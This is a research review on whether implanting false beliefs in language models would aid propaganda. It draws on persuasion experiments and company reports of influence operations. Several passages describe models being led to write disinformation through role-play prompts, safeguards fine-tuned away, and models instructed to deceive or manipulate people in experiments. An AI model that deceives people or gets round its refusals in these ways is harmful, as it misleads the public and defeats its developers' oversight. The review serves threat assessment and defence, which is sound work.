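A model can write well in support of a claim that it would call false if asked directly. Schlicht (2024), in *Evaluating the propensity of generative AI for producing harmful disinformation*, first asked Copilot, Gemini and GPT-4o whether 50 false claims were correct. In 149 of 150 cases, the model either called the claim false or declined to answer. Schlicht then asked for news-style articles that presented the same claims as true, with the model playing roles such as a novelist or an influencer. The models produced disinformation, GPT-4o the most. Because Schlicht counted a declined answer as a pass, the score may slightly overstate the models' ability to identify the claims as false.

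Knowing the truth may even make a model better at writing disinformation. Suppose an operator wants an article blaming the wrong country for shooting down an airliner. A capable model that knows the facts can get the airline, date and route right, so that the only false claim is the one the operator wants readers to believe. It can also keep later articles consistent with the first. A model that researchers have made generally ignorant might get the year of the crash wrong, and a journalist could then quickly dismiss the article.

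Vykopal and colleagues noticed that a few of their models had no training data on the war in Ukraine and wrote implausible articles about it. Adding a paragraph of background to the request fixed the problem. The researchers also scored each article on whether it offered new, plausible arguments and avoided claims that a reader could easily refute. Among three sizes of GPT-3, the larger models were better at supporting the false stories with new arguments. But size improves a model's writing as well as its knowledge, and the largest of the three was also trained on more recent text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge.

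In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at how much work a false article makes for people who have to check it. They collected 5,880 articles on 60 topics from seven leading models, and had another model rate how credible the sources looked and how much effort checking would take. Having an AI agent check an article cost 3 to 169 times as much as writing it. Some articles cited real institutions to support claims that the agent couldn't settle without an expert or unpublished data.

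These results show that capable models can write falsehoods that are hard to refute, but not that knowledge is the reason. Most of the articles came from specialised generation methods rather than direct requests, and the ratings describe how hard an article looks to check at first sight.

None of these studies compares a knowledgeable model told to lie with a copy made ignorant on the same task, so it is only an inference that the first would write better propaganda. The inference seems fairly safe for the weak copies used in Induce-then-Contrast Decoding (ICD), which make errors that nobody chose. It is much less safe for SDF models, which keep most of their other knowledge and have learned a detailed, consistent version of the false story. A simple, direct test would be to ask both kinds of model for the same article and time how long fact-checkers need to refute each one.

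Knowledge of a topic can also make a model less likely to write what the operator wants. In tests by Vykopal and colleagues, models objected more often to notorious hoaxes, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, than to false stories about a single country or region. The researchers suggest that the models had too little information about the regional stories to refute them. A model that lacks this information may therefore be more likely to write a false story but worse at writing it. But adding the background paragraph made models more likely to support the story and made their writing more plausible, and it takes almost no effort compared with retraining.

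### Refusals, records and private models

If every capable model refused, the baseline would be much lower and a published method could add more. Some developers are getting close to that level of refusal with their own products. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections, in which Claude Opus 4.7 handled all of them properly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8 per cent. In longer simulated conversations imitating an influence operation's tactics, the figures were 94 and 90 per cent.

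Anthropic tested its own models, and outsiders don't always see the same trend. In its election-integrity tests, Anthropic found fewer failed and borderline replies from Claude Opus 5 than from the earlier Opus 4.8. Quelle and colleagues found the reverse, with Opus 5 relaying about 13 per cent of the claims they tested and Opus 4.8 about 3 per cent. Both results can be right, because Anthropic used multi-turn conversations about elections, while Quelle and colleagues asked for posts on foreign states' claims. Anthropic also adds safety instructions on its own website, which improve the model's handling of harmful requests. Quelle and colleagues used the models through a developer service, presumably without those instructions.

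Another drawback of a hosted model for an operator is that the company can see how people use it. Anthropic runs automatic filters for violations and has a team that investigates organised abuse. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that this team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence operations. Williams and colleagues think patterns of use are a better sign of abuse than any single request. One request for an angry post about a local election looks like thousands of legitimate ones, but a customer who requests hundreds of such posts in different voices stands out.

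A careful operator has a reason to run a model privately, and that reason gets stronger as refusals and monitoring improve. This is the best argument that models altered to be confidently wrong could matter more in future. But the operator could instead download an open-weight model that already complies, or one of the thousands fine-tuned to disable the safeguards, and instruct it to lie. A private altered model should be compared with the best of these alternatives, running on the same hardware.

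Implanting a belief could still have an advantage over telling a model to deceive, because the model may refuse a request to deceive as harmful, whereas with an implanted belief it only has to answer an ordinary question. This advantage could make SDF more attractive to an operator if future open-weight models had refusals that were hard to remove. None of the studies here tested it, and too many open models currently comply with requests to deceive for it to matter much.

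Private models are also becoming more capable. Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without a person prompting each step. The latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards in place, but when these were removed, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. Nobody outside the company can download those two models, but open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months. Anyone judging a new method should therefore compare it with the open models available when it is released, because a comparison with older ones will overstate its usefulness to an attacker.

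## Checking whether the falsehoods would persuade anyone

False text is of no use to an attacker if nobody believes it. Experiments on people measure how much AI-written falsehoods change beliefs, and some also help to show whether the falsehood itself or the confident wording persuades readers. If neither makes text much more persuasive, a method that makes a model confidently wrong won't make it more useful for propaganda.

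### Reading a false article

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns in Iran or Russia and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write new articles on the same topics. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two of the topics and said whether they agreed with the main claims, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall. Answers on topics the person hadn't read about served as the comparison.

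Without reading an article, 24.4 per cent of respondents agreed with the claim, compared with 43.5 per cent after reading a GPT-3 article and 47.4 per cent after reading the original propaganda. When the researchers dropped the two GPT-3 articles (out of 18) that did not make the intended point, agreement rose to 45.6 per cent. It reached 52.7 per cent when they also improved the instructions and counted only the best article on each topic. That last figure overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness, because the researchers picked the best articles using the survey results, which a propagandist wouldn't have in advance.

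So a model that is now very old could write propaganda nearly as persuasive as propaganda written by people, without anyone tampering with its knowledge. The experiment included no truthful articles, so it can't show whether falsehood made the propaganda more persuasive.

Telling readers that AI wrote a text doesn't seem to protect them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, and their views moved by 9.74 percentage points on average. Most people who saw a label believed it, but the labels didn't significantly change how far their views moved. Whether people can spot AI text therefore matters less. In a small study of 154 people, *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that participants couldn't reliably do so.

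### Persuasion by conversation

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest test of this. They had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, then compared their opinions with those of people who had no such conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52 per cent.

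The researchers also tested different persuasion strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values did less well. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

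The most persuasive strategies and training methods also tended to make the models less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78 per cent were accurate. These figures don't establish that the false claims made the model more persuasive.

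People may instead be responding to the amount of apparent evidence, with the errors as a by-product, and this explanation fits the numbers at least as well. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes presumably runs out of good ones. By a rough calculation, the instruction to use facts also roughly doubled the number of accurate claims, from under 8 to over 15.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it became slightly less persuasive (by 0.7 points, which could be chance). Across all their conditions, the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion after they controlled for the total number of claims. The first test is weak because the instruction added so few falsehoods that it could hardly have had much effect either way. Both results still count against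 the idea that making a model less accurate makes it more persuasive.

A different kind of training did help. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best, then sent that one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone judging a paper's risk should worry more about a method like this than about one that only lowers accuracy.

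### Truthful and deceptive persuasion compared

Quiz questions are a better test of whether falsehoods persuade than political questions, because they have right answers, while people can argue honestly for either side of a political question. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers while Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human tried to talk them into a right or wrong one. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent right, compared with 82.4 per cent when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. Humans arguing for the wrong answer lowered accuracy by about half as much as Claude did.

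Deceptive persuasion lowered accuracy by 15.1 points and truthful persuasion raised it by 12.2, but deception had more answers it could change. About 30 per cent of answers would have been wrong without help, and truthful persuasion corrected a net figure of roughly 41 per cent of those. Deception spoiled only about 22 per cent of the answers that would have been right. By that measure truthful persuasion was more effective, perhaps because people who knew the answer were harder to persuade.

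Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found less of an advantage for the truth. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed science and logic questions with GPT-4.5. On the final question, chosen because the student was unsure of it, the model persuaded them 82 per cent of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76 per cent when it argued for a true one, a difference that could be chance. Across four experiments, arguments for true answers were more persuasive only when people were already very confident.

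Whether a falsehood persuades people also depends on how plausible it sounds. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants agreed with a model's wrong answers more often than its right ones (78.2 against 67.2 per cent). The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the model's errors matched what many participants would have guessed.

The experiment closest to real disinformation concerns conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that aircraft spray chemicals to control behaviour. A model then argued for or against it. The table shows how far belief moved in the intended direction on a 0-to-100 scale, and how many of the model's claims were false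 when it promoted the theory.

| Model | False claims when promoting (%) | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed by training | 26.5 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 22.8 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | 5.9 | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6 | 16.1 | 25.3 |
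| Grok 4 | 82.1 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

On average, most models promoted false theories about as well as they debunked them. But debunking more often led to very large changes in belief. In the first study, 16 per cent of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. A fourth current model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

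### Whether falsehood adds force

The third row of the table is the best evidence that falsehoods add persuasive power. Telling GPT-4o to use only true claims cut its power to promote conspiracies by well over half and left its debunking almost unchanged. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model argued against the theory instead of promoting it. But even when it did promote the theory, its effect was only 64 per cent of the standard model's. The average number of relevant, checkable claims per conversation was nearly the same in the two studies (12.6 and 12.0), so a shortage of claims doesn't explain the loss.

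Another of Costello and colleagues' results suggests instead that persuasion didn't depend much on falsehoods. In the quarter of the standard model's conspiracy conversations where its claims were most accurate, belief still rose by 11.5 points, almost the same as the overall average. The model could mislead people by choosing suggestive true facts and leaving out the context. The two results may differ because the instruction to be truthful also made the model argue less forcefully, or because the accurate conversations concerned theories with more true facts to support them. Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini and raised belief more, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show how much falsehoods matter.

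Two further experiments are consistent with deception having a modest effect. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 1,192 people statements, about half of them true, with GPT-3's verdict and sometimes its reasons. For news headlines, deceptive explanations moved ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones on a five-point scale. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and they had selected the explanations for quality. People whose first rating was roughly right also had less room to move towards the truth, so honest explanations could move them less. Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were less effective at making people believe false headlines.

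*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) compared two sets of instructions for Gemini 3 Pro in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One set told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt, and the other told it to pursue the same goal without inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone. On public policy, the manipulative version used such tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies, against 8.8 per cent for the other, but was no more persuasive. The manipulative version was more persuasive on some measures when the subject was an investment fund or a food supplement that the researchers had made up.

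Falsehoods probably help persuade people when true arguments are scarce. Both sides of a tax debate have plenty of facts to use, but few facts support blaming the wrong country for shooting down an airliner. A propagandist making that accusation would probably do better with invented facts, which a model can supply when told to.

### Whether confident wording adds force

People rely more on answers that sound certain. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that began with different phrases. They did so 96 per cent of the time after "I am certain it's", 68 per cent after the more neutral "I would answer it's", and 4 per cent after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Expressing doubt therefore lowered reliance more than expressing certainty raised it. The figures are all multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 responses.

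A model's confidence can also make users more confident. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), with 1,364 participants, those who saw a model's confidence score beside its answer seemed to become more confident in their own answers than those who saw only the model's answer. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* describes earlier work by Steyvers and colleagues in which people trusted a model's answers more than the model's own probabilities justified.

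The effect looks smaller in a live argument. Liu and colleagues counted words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", in their persuaders' messages. Claude used more of them than the humans did, which statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of its roughly 8-point lead. Hedging words made no measurable difference. The analysis was exploratory, and the words of certainty may only be correlated with something else that persuades.

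Confident wording may therefore help a falsehood, but an operator can get it by asking for it.

### How long the effect lasts

Most of these experiments measured beliefs within minutes. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), for example, reports shifts of about 16 points among 1,035 people after manipulative chats, but includes no later measurement. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. That effect was on political opinions, and false beliefs may last longer or fade sooner.

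Ethical limits make this hard to test. Costello and colleagues couldn't leave people believing a conspiracy theory, so after each misleading conversation they told the participants what had happened and had a second AI rebut the false claims. After this debriefing, belief in the first study fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation.

This correction was close to ideal because it came immediately, addressed each false claim and told people that the model had misled them. Outside an experiment, a correction may arrive days later or never, so the result shows that people can give up such beliefs but not how often they would.

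People were also less willing to repeat a conspiracy theory than to believe it. Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 participants to write a social media post before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share willing to publish a post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 points. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the share rose by less than 9 points, which could be chance, although both models had changed private beliefs substantially. A propagandist who needs the audience to pass the story on may get less help from these models than the belief scores suggest.

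### Why effects outside the laboratory are probably smaller

Experimenters pay people to read the article or hold the conversation, while real propaganda has to compete for attention. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study stayed for about nine minutes on average, longer than they had to stay to be paid. But they had signed up for a study, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political discussions with a chatbot.

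Suppose a conversation moves opinions by 9 points and 40 per cent of that change remains after a month, leaving 3.6 points. If one adult in a hundred has the conversation, the average change across the population after a month is less than 0.04 points.

Participants also hear only one side. In ordinary life they would hear from friends who disagree and see news reports that give a different account. Researchers often pick claims on which people are easy to persuade, whereas a campaign can't choose how sure its audience already is. Costello and colleagues asked for theories people were unsure about, and Jones and colleagues left until last the question each student was least confident about.

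These are reasons to expect smaller effects, not measurements of them. Goldstein and colleagues also point out that someone who reads dozens of false articles may be persuaded more than someone who reads one, so their single-article result could understate the effect of repeated exposure.

### People who come to a chatbot for answers

The argument about attention is weaker for chatbots, because their users have already chosen to ask. Jones and colleagues found that people followed advice from a language model more often than advice from another person (83 versus 65 per cent).

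Experience protects users only if they find out when the model was wrong. When Jones and colleagues showed participants the correct answers after each conversation, participants followed a consistently accurate assistant 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. When participants weren't shown the answers, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the accurate one. Someone who asks a model who shot down an airliner will rarely be told afterwards whether its answer was correct.

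General warnings may not change much. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who saw warnings about the risks of using AI for health information trusted it less than people who didn't (2.73 against 3.13 on a five-point scale), but they were just as confident in their decisions about whether to rely on it.

Some users become more careful. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's success at arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question. Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction.

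So the laboratory results are probably more realistic for a chatbot that misinforms its users (route 2) than for propaganda articles (route 1). They may be most realistic when an outsider gets a falsehood into a chatbot that people already use and trust (route 3).

### Implanted beliefs and instructed lies

In all the persuasion experiments above, researchers told a model what to argue or had it complete a given verdict. None of the experiments compared a model with an implanted belief against the same model told to lie, which is the comparison that matters most for synthetic document finetuning (SDF).

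The closest evidence is in the first two rows of the table. Costello and colleagues gave the same instruction to a standard version of GPT-4o and to one whose safeguards had been trained away. The altered model raised people's belief by only 1.7 points more than the standard one, a difference that could be due to chance. But the training removed refusals and did not implant any belief in the model.

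An implanted belief might help a model in a long argument. Jones and colleagues saw that GPT-4.5 sometimes struggled to defend a false position coherently, whereas an SDF model has a consistent invented world to draw on.

On the other hand, users may not be able to tell a lie from an honest error. After talking to an assistant that had been wrong every time, students in Jones and colleagues' study thought it was about as likely that the assistant was mistaken as that someone had told it to mislead them. If users can't tell, a model that believes its false claims will be little more persuasive than one that is lying.

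Researchers could test persuasion directly by implanting one plausible falsehood in an open-weight model, prompting an unaltered copy to argue for the same falsehood, and randomly assigning people to talk to one or the other. Some participants should only ask a question, and others should have a reason to argue back, because SDF has its clearest advantage over a prompt when users push back. To keep the test ethical, the falsehood could concern something harmless, such as the right oven temperature for a cake.

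## Checking what real influence operations use AI for

Companies that host AI models can see what their customers type, and some publish accounts of the influence operations they ban. These accounts show what propagandists want from a language model better than any laboratory test does. In five campaigns that OpenAI described between June and October 2026, the operators used ChatGPT for ordinary work, such as writing comments, polishing articles and reporting to their bosses. Investigators did not report induced hallucination, synthetic document finetuning (SDF) or knowledge editing in any of the five. This is only weak evidence that nobody uses such methods, because the companies can't see models that operators run privately.

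### Rating how far a campaign gets

OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 for the Brookings Institution. Nimmo later joined OpenAI to investigate influence operations. The scale has six categories, and a campaign moves up as its material spreads beyond the accounts its operators control.

| Category | How far the material has spread | OpenAI's 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|
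| 1 | One platform, and no real users outside the campaign pick it up | Two Chinese campaigns (June) |
| 2 | Several platforms without pickup, or one platform with some | Iranian social media comments (October) |
| 3 | Several platforms, with pickup by real users | Russian "Burke Institute" campaign, at the lower end (August) |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into established media | Iranian articles (October) |
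| 5 | A politician, celebrity or other prominent person repeats it or responds | Russian "Dark Clark" campaign (October) |
| 6 | It leads to a change of policy or a risk of violence | None of these |

Few of the campaigns that OpenAI tracks score above 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). Dark Clark was the first campaign the company had reported with a score of 5.

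The scale measures where material appears, not whether people believe it. An article in an established outlet can be rated 4 even if hardly anyone reads it, and a 5 may depend on the reaction of one well-known person. A high rating therefore doesn't show that a campaign changed many minds, or that AI was the reason it spread.

### A Russian campaign with its own research centre

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian campaign and an Iranian one. OpenAI named the Russian campaign Dark Clark after Mia Clark, the invented head of a research centre in Latin America. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, but they also seem to have tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

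The Social Research Center presented itself as a platform for research on Latin America's Indian diaspora and the region's relations with India. Using Clark's name, the operators hired local researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. OpenAI concluded that the operators controlled the centre partly because they discussed wage scales and dismissals with ChatGPT. The researchers apparently did not know who was behind the centre. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI believes they "conducted research tasks in good faith".

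*OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. ChatGPT could have written 60 articles in an afternoon for almost nothing. The operators paid people instead, presumably because real researchers can interview experts and make an institution look genuine. A false claim from such a centre would be more credible than the same claim from an unknown account.

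The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unidentified superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) also describes AI-generated fakes as a minority of the workload. Neither outlet gives a percentage. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians, like many people, were using AI to do less work, and that this helped get them caught.

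The operators did make some fakes, using ChatGPT to write documents, which they passed off as leaks, and scripts for audio recordings. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government then denied this. In another recording, a voice posing as Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulted Ecuadorians.

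The operators chose these falsehoods themselves. SDF would also let them do that, but an ordinary model can write a short script like that when told to.

The campaign's high rating came from a hoax in Peru. By their own account, the operators used a fake email address to pose as Lima's regional education authority. They told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event, and a Polish outlet then covered the story. In response, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

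OpenAI rated the campaign a 5 because of that politician's response. AI seems to have had little to do with it. The schools took the instructions for an official request, and the politician was reacting to an event that had apparently taken place.

OpenAI found the press coverage, but the claim that several schools had sent back photographs comes only from the operators' own reports. In those reports, the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Subordinates have a reason to exaggerate their success to superiors, so even a detailed internal report is poor evidence of a campaign's effect.

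### An Iranian campaign that got past editors

The Iranian operators relied much more on ChatGPT's writing. In the campaign OpenAI named Bogus Bylines, they invented seven authors, most of them supposedly American. Almost 100 articles appeared under these names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Most were about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and publication sped up in March, after war broke out.

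*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how an operator gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked it to assess the draft against a particular outlet's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested revisions and, once the operator approved them, wrote a covering email to the editor. The operators also had it write a professional biography for one of the authors and set up social media profiles themselves for several. An editor who looked up a name might therefore find a biography, earlier articles and a few profiles that seemed to confirm one another.

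One of the invented authors, Ervin B. Hoskins, got a column into the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. The publisher didn't check who Hoskins was because the column came from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper for years. PeaceVoice didn't know Hoskins was invented either. Middle East Monitor, a British website, published at least 21 articles by four of the authors. Others appeared on the American site Daily Kos, in a community section where people can post without prior review.

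The quality of the text did matter here, because fluent English that suited each outlet helped the operators get published. Linvill told NPR that AI had given them language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled with this a few years ago. Mina points out that the articles weren't necessarily false, since a writer can fairly criticize American policy while hiding who commissioned the article.

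The same operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the comments Category 2 and the articles Category 4. The comparison is useful because the operators had the same AI tool for both, and the biggest difference was where the text appeared. But it is partly circular, because placement in established media moves a campaign into Category 4. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but many of the articles drew little response from readers.

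OpenAI thinks the campaign looks like the work of a commercial firm for hire, though it couldn't identify the firm. Such a firm has clients to satisfy, and it can show them a published article even if nobody reads it.

### Campaigns that stayed small

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns from China that got almost no attention. The first campaign's operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans on X, posted that data centres were raising ordinary people's electricity bills, and linked to genuine news stories about the power market. The second campaign's operators produced cartoons and short comments attacking American tariffs and technology policy. One of the operators called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts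 that flood a platform.

A lot of this work was clerical. The data-centre group asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and used it to extract usernames, format worksheets and edit work reports, including one about building believable accounts on Facebook. When the group asked for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, ChatGPT refused.

The operators of the data-centre campaign lied about who they were, but they joined a real argument about electricity prices and didn't depend on an invented fact. The plainest falsehood in the case, that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, came from X accounts that seemed to belong to the same network as the tariff group. OpenAI found no sign that its models had written those posts. OpenAI also had an interest in publicising the case, because the campaign targeted it and it needs data centres.

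A Russian campaign with a more elaborate front did slightly better. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an expert community based in Israel. Its website ranks countries on a "sovereignty index" that favours Russia. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the site. One of them also generated a Telegram channel's German posts criticising Ukraine and the German government, and another repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of what such channels had been doing.

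The articles on the website did not come from OpenAI's models. The company checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One, on migration governance, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the site also listed experts who had died before the institute existed. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor who was on the list, said she had no connection with the institute. The institute maintains that it is a legitimate think tank.

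OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category 3. The campaign's posts got few views, although its Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. The operators filled the site with other people's research to make it look scholarly, and put their own message in the index and its accompanying reports.

### What held the campaigns back

Writing was rarely the main obstacle. The Chinese operators could produce as many comments as they liked, but hardly anyone saw them. The more successful operators relied on the credibility of others, such as an education authority in Peru or a trusted supplier of columns in Florida.

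OpenAI sees the same pattern in the 30 covert operations it has exposed over two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny. Operations that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. The company wrote that the two October campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Nimmo made a similar point in a 2024 article carried by the Californian broadcaster KQED, saying that AI helps operators write more and translate better but doesn't solve their main problem, distribution.

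Other companies have described similar uses. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) reported that influence operators used Gemini for research, translation, inventing personas and finding ways to reach more people.

It is hard to tell from cases like these how much AI adds, because nobody knows how the same campaign would have done without it. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring this in *Generative propaganda*, published in PNAS Nexus. They studied DCWeekly, a Russia-linked propaganda website that started using OpenAI's models in September 2023. They compared the site's output before and after that date, then ran a survey experiment in which people read articles from both periods.

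After the change, DCWeekly published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and they were about as persuasive as before. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, since the site might have been growing anyway. But the result fits the persuasion experiments, and the site used a model that was available to anyone who paid for it.

Poor language did sometimes give operators away. The Burke website referred to Germany's former governing parties as "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because someone had machine-translated a Slavic word for traffic light. A Telegram channel whose logo one of the operators had made with ChatGPT promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". Any good chatbot could have corrected both phrases. So propagandists can still gain from better text, but the gain comes from fluency, which the methods for making models wrong don't improve.

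Those methods do not provide an audience either. Someone who builds a chatbot that blames the wrong country for shooting down an airliner still has to persuade people to use it. The Social Research Center suggests how an operator might try, by putting the chatbot on the website of an institution that does real work. That would take months of paid work, and training the model might be the smallest part of it.

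### Operators who run their own models

Some operators don't depend on American companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a person with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan "cyber special operations", including one against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI later noted that China's strategy for such operations emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on local machines. It couldn't explain why the two groups in its June report had used ChatGPT instead.

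In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University publicised leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The documents describe a system that collects data on individuals, including American politicians, and produces messages tailored to them, reportedly with help from a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. A system like this gets its power from its data about the targets, which the operator can put in a prompt without changing what the model treats as true.

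Iran has had more trouble building its own AI. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* describes how sanctions and economic problems have held back Iran's national strategy to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. Iranian groups still used language models in influence operations. These constraints may help explain why Iranian operators used ChatGPT through VPNs, but they wouldn't necessarily prevent SDF, which requires only fine-tuning.

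In 2025 the same security company reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, was very likely running its own uncensored versions of Llama 3, which no longer refused requests. Its operators therefore seem to have wanted a model that would write whatever they asked, and a model doesn't need false beliefs to do that.

Other operators pay for subscriptions. Lautman reports that in July 2026 an investigation by INPACT, a group that tracks Russian influence, found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude belonging to a Politology coordinator in the Central African Republic. Politology grew out of the network of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of the Wagner mercenary group. Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT about Politology more than about any other Russian organisation and claimed credit for some of Politology's stunts, but OpenAI could not establish that the two were the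 same. The invoices are evidence from the operator's side that an experienced Russian network was buying ordinary commercial models, though it may have had others too.

An operator can also customise a commercial model without training it. In one case that Anthropic published in September 2026, an operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. Mina reports that the operator used the results in conversations with people who didn't know they were talking to an impersonator. This is one of the more sophisticated uses in the companies' reports, and it required only a collection of text and an instruction.

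### What the companies can't see

An AI company can see only the parts of a campaign that use its own models. OpenAI found that Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports, but it couldn't see the rest of their work. They may have written the campaign material themselves or used another company's model.

OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes one example of such mixing, a Russian campaign that used other companies' AI tools to make videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives another, an operation that Anthropic exposed that year and that had links to people OpenAI had already banned in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI could connect the two cases because both had published their findings. Neither company can inspect a model on an operator's own computer, where someone would most likely use SDF or knowledge editing.

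The operators that companies catch may also be the less careful ones. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices* quotes Linvill, who questioned whether China would use OpenAI's models if it were serious about influencing the debate over data centres. A better-organised group would have good reason to avoid a company that reads its prompts and publishes them.

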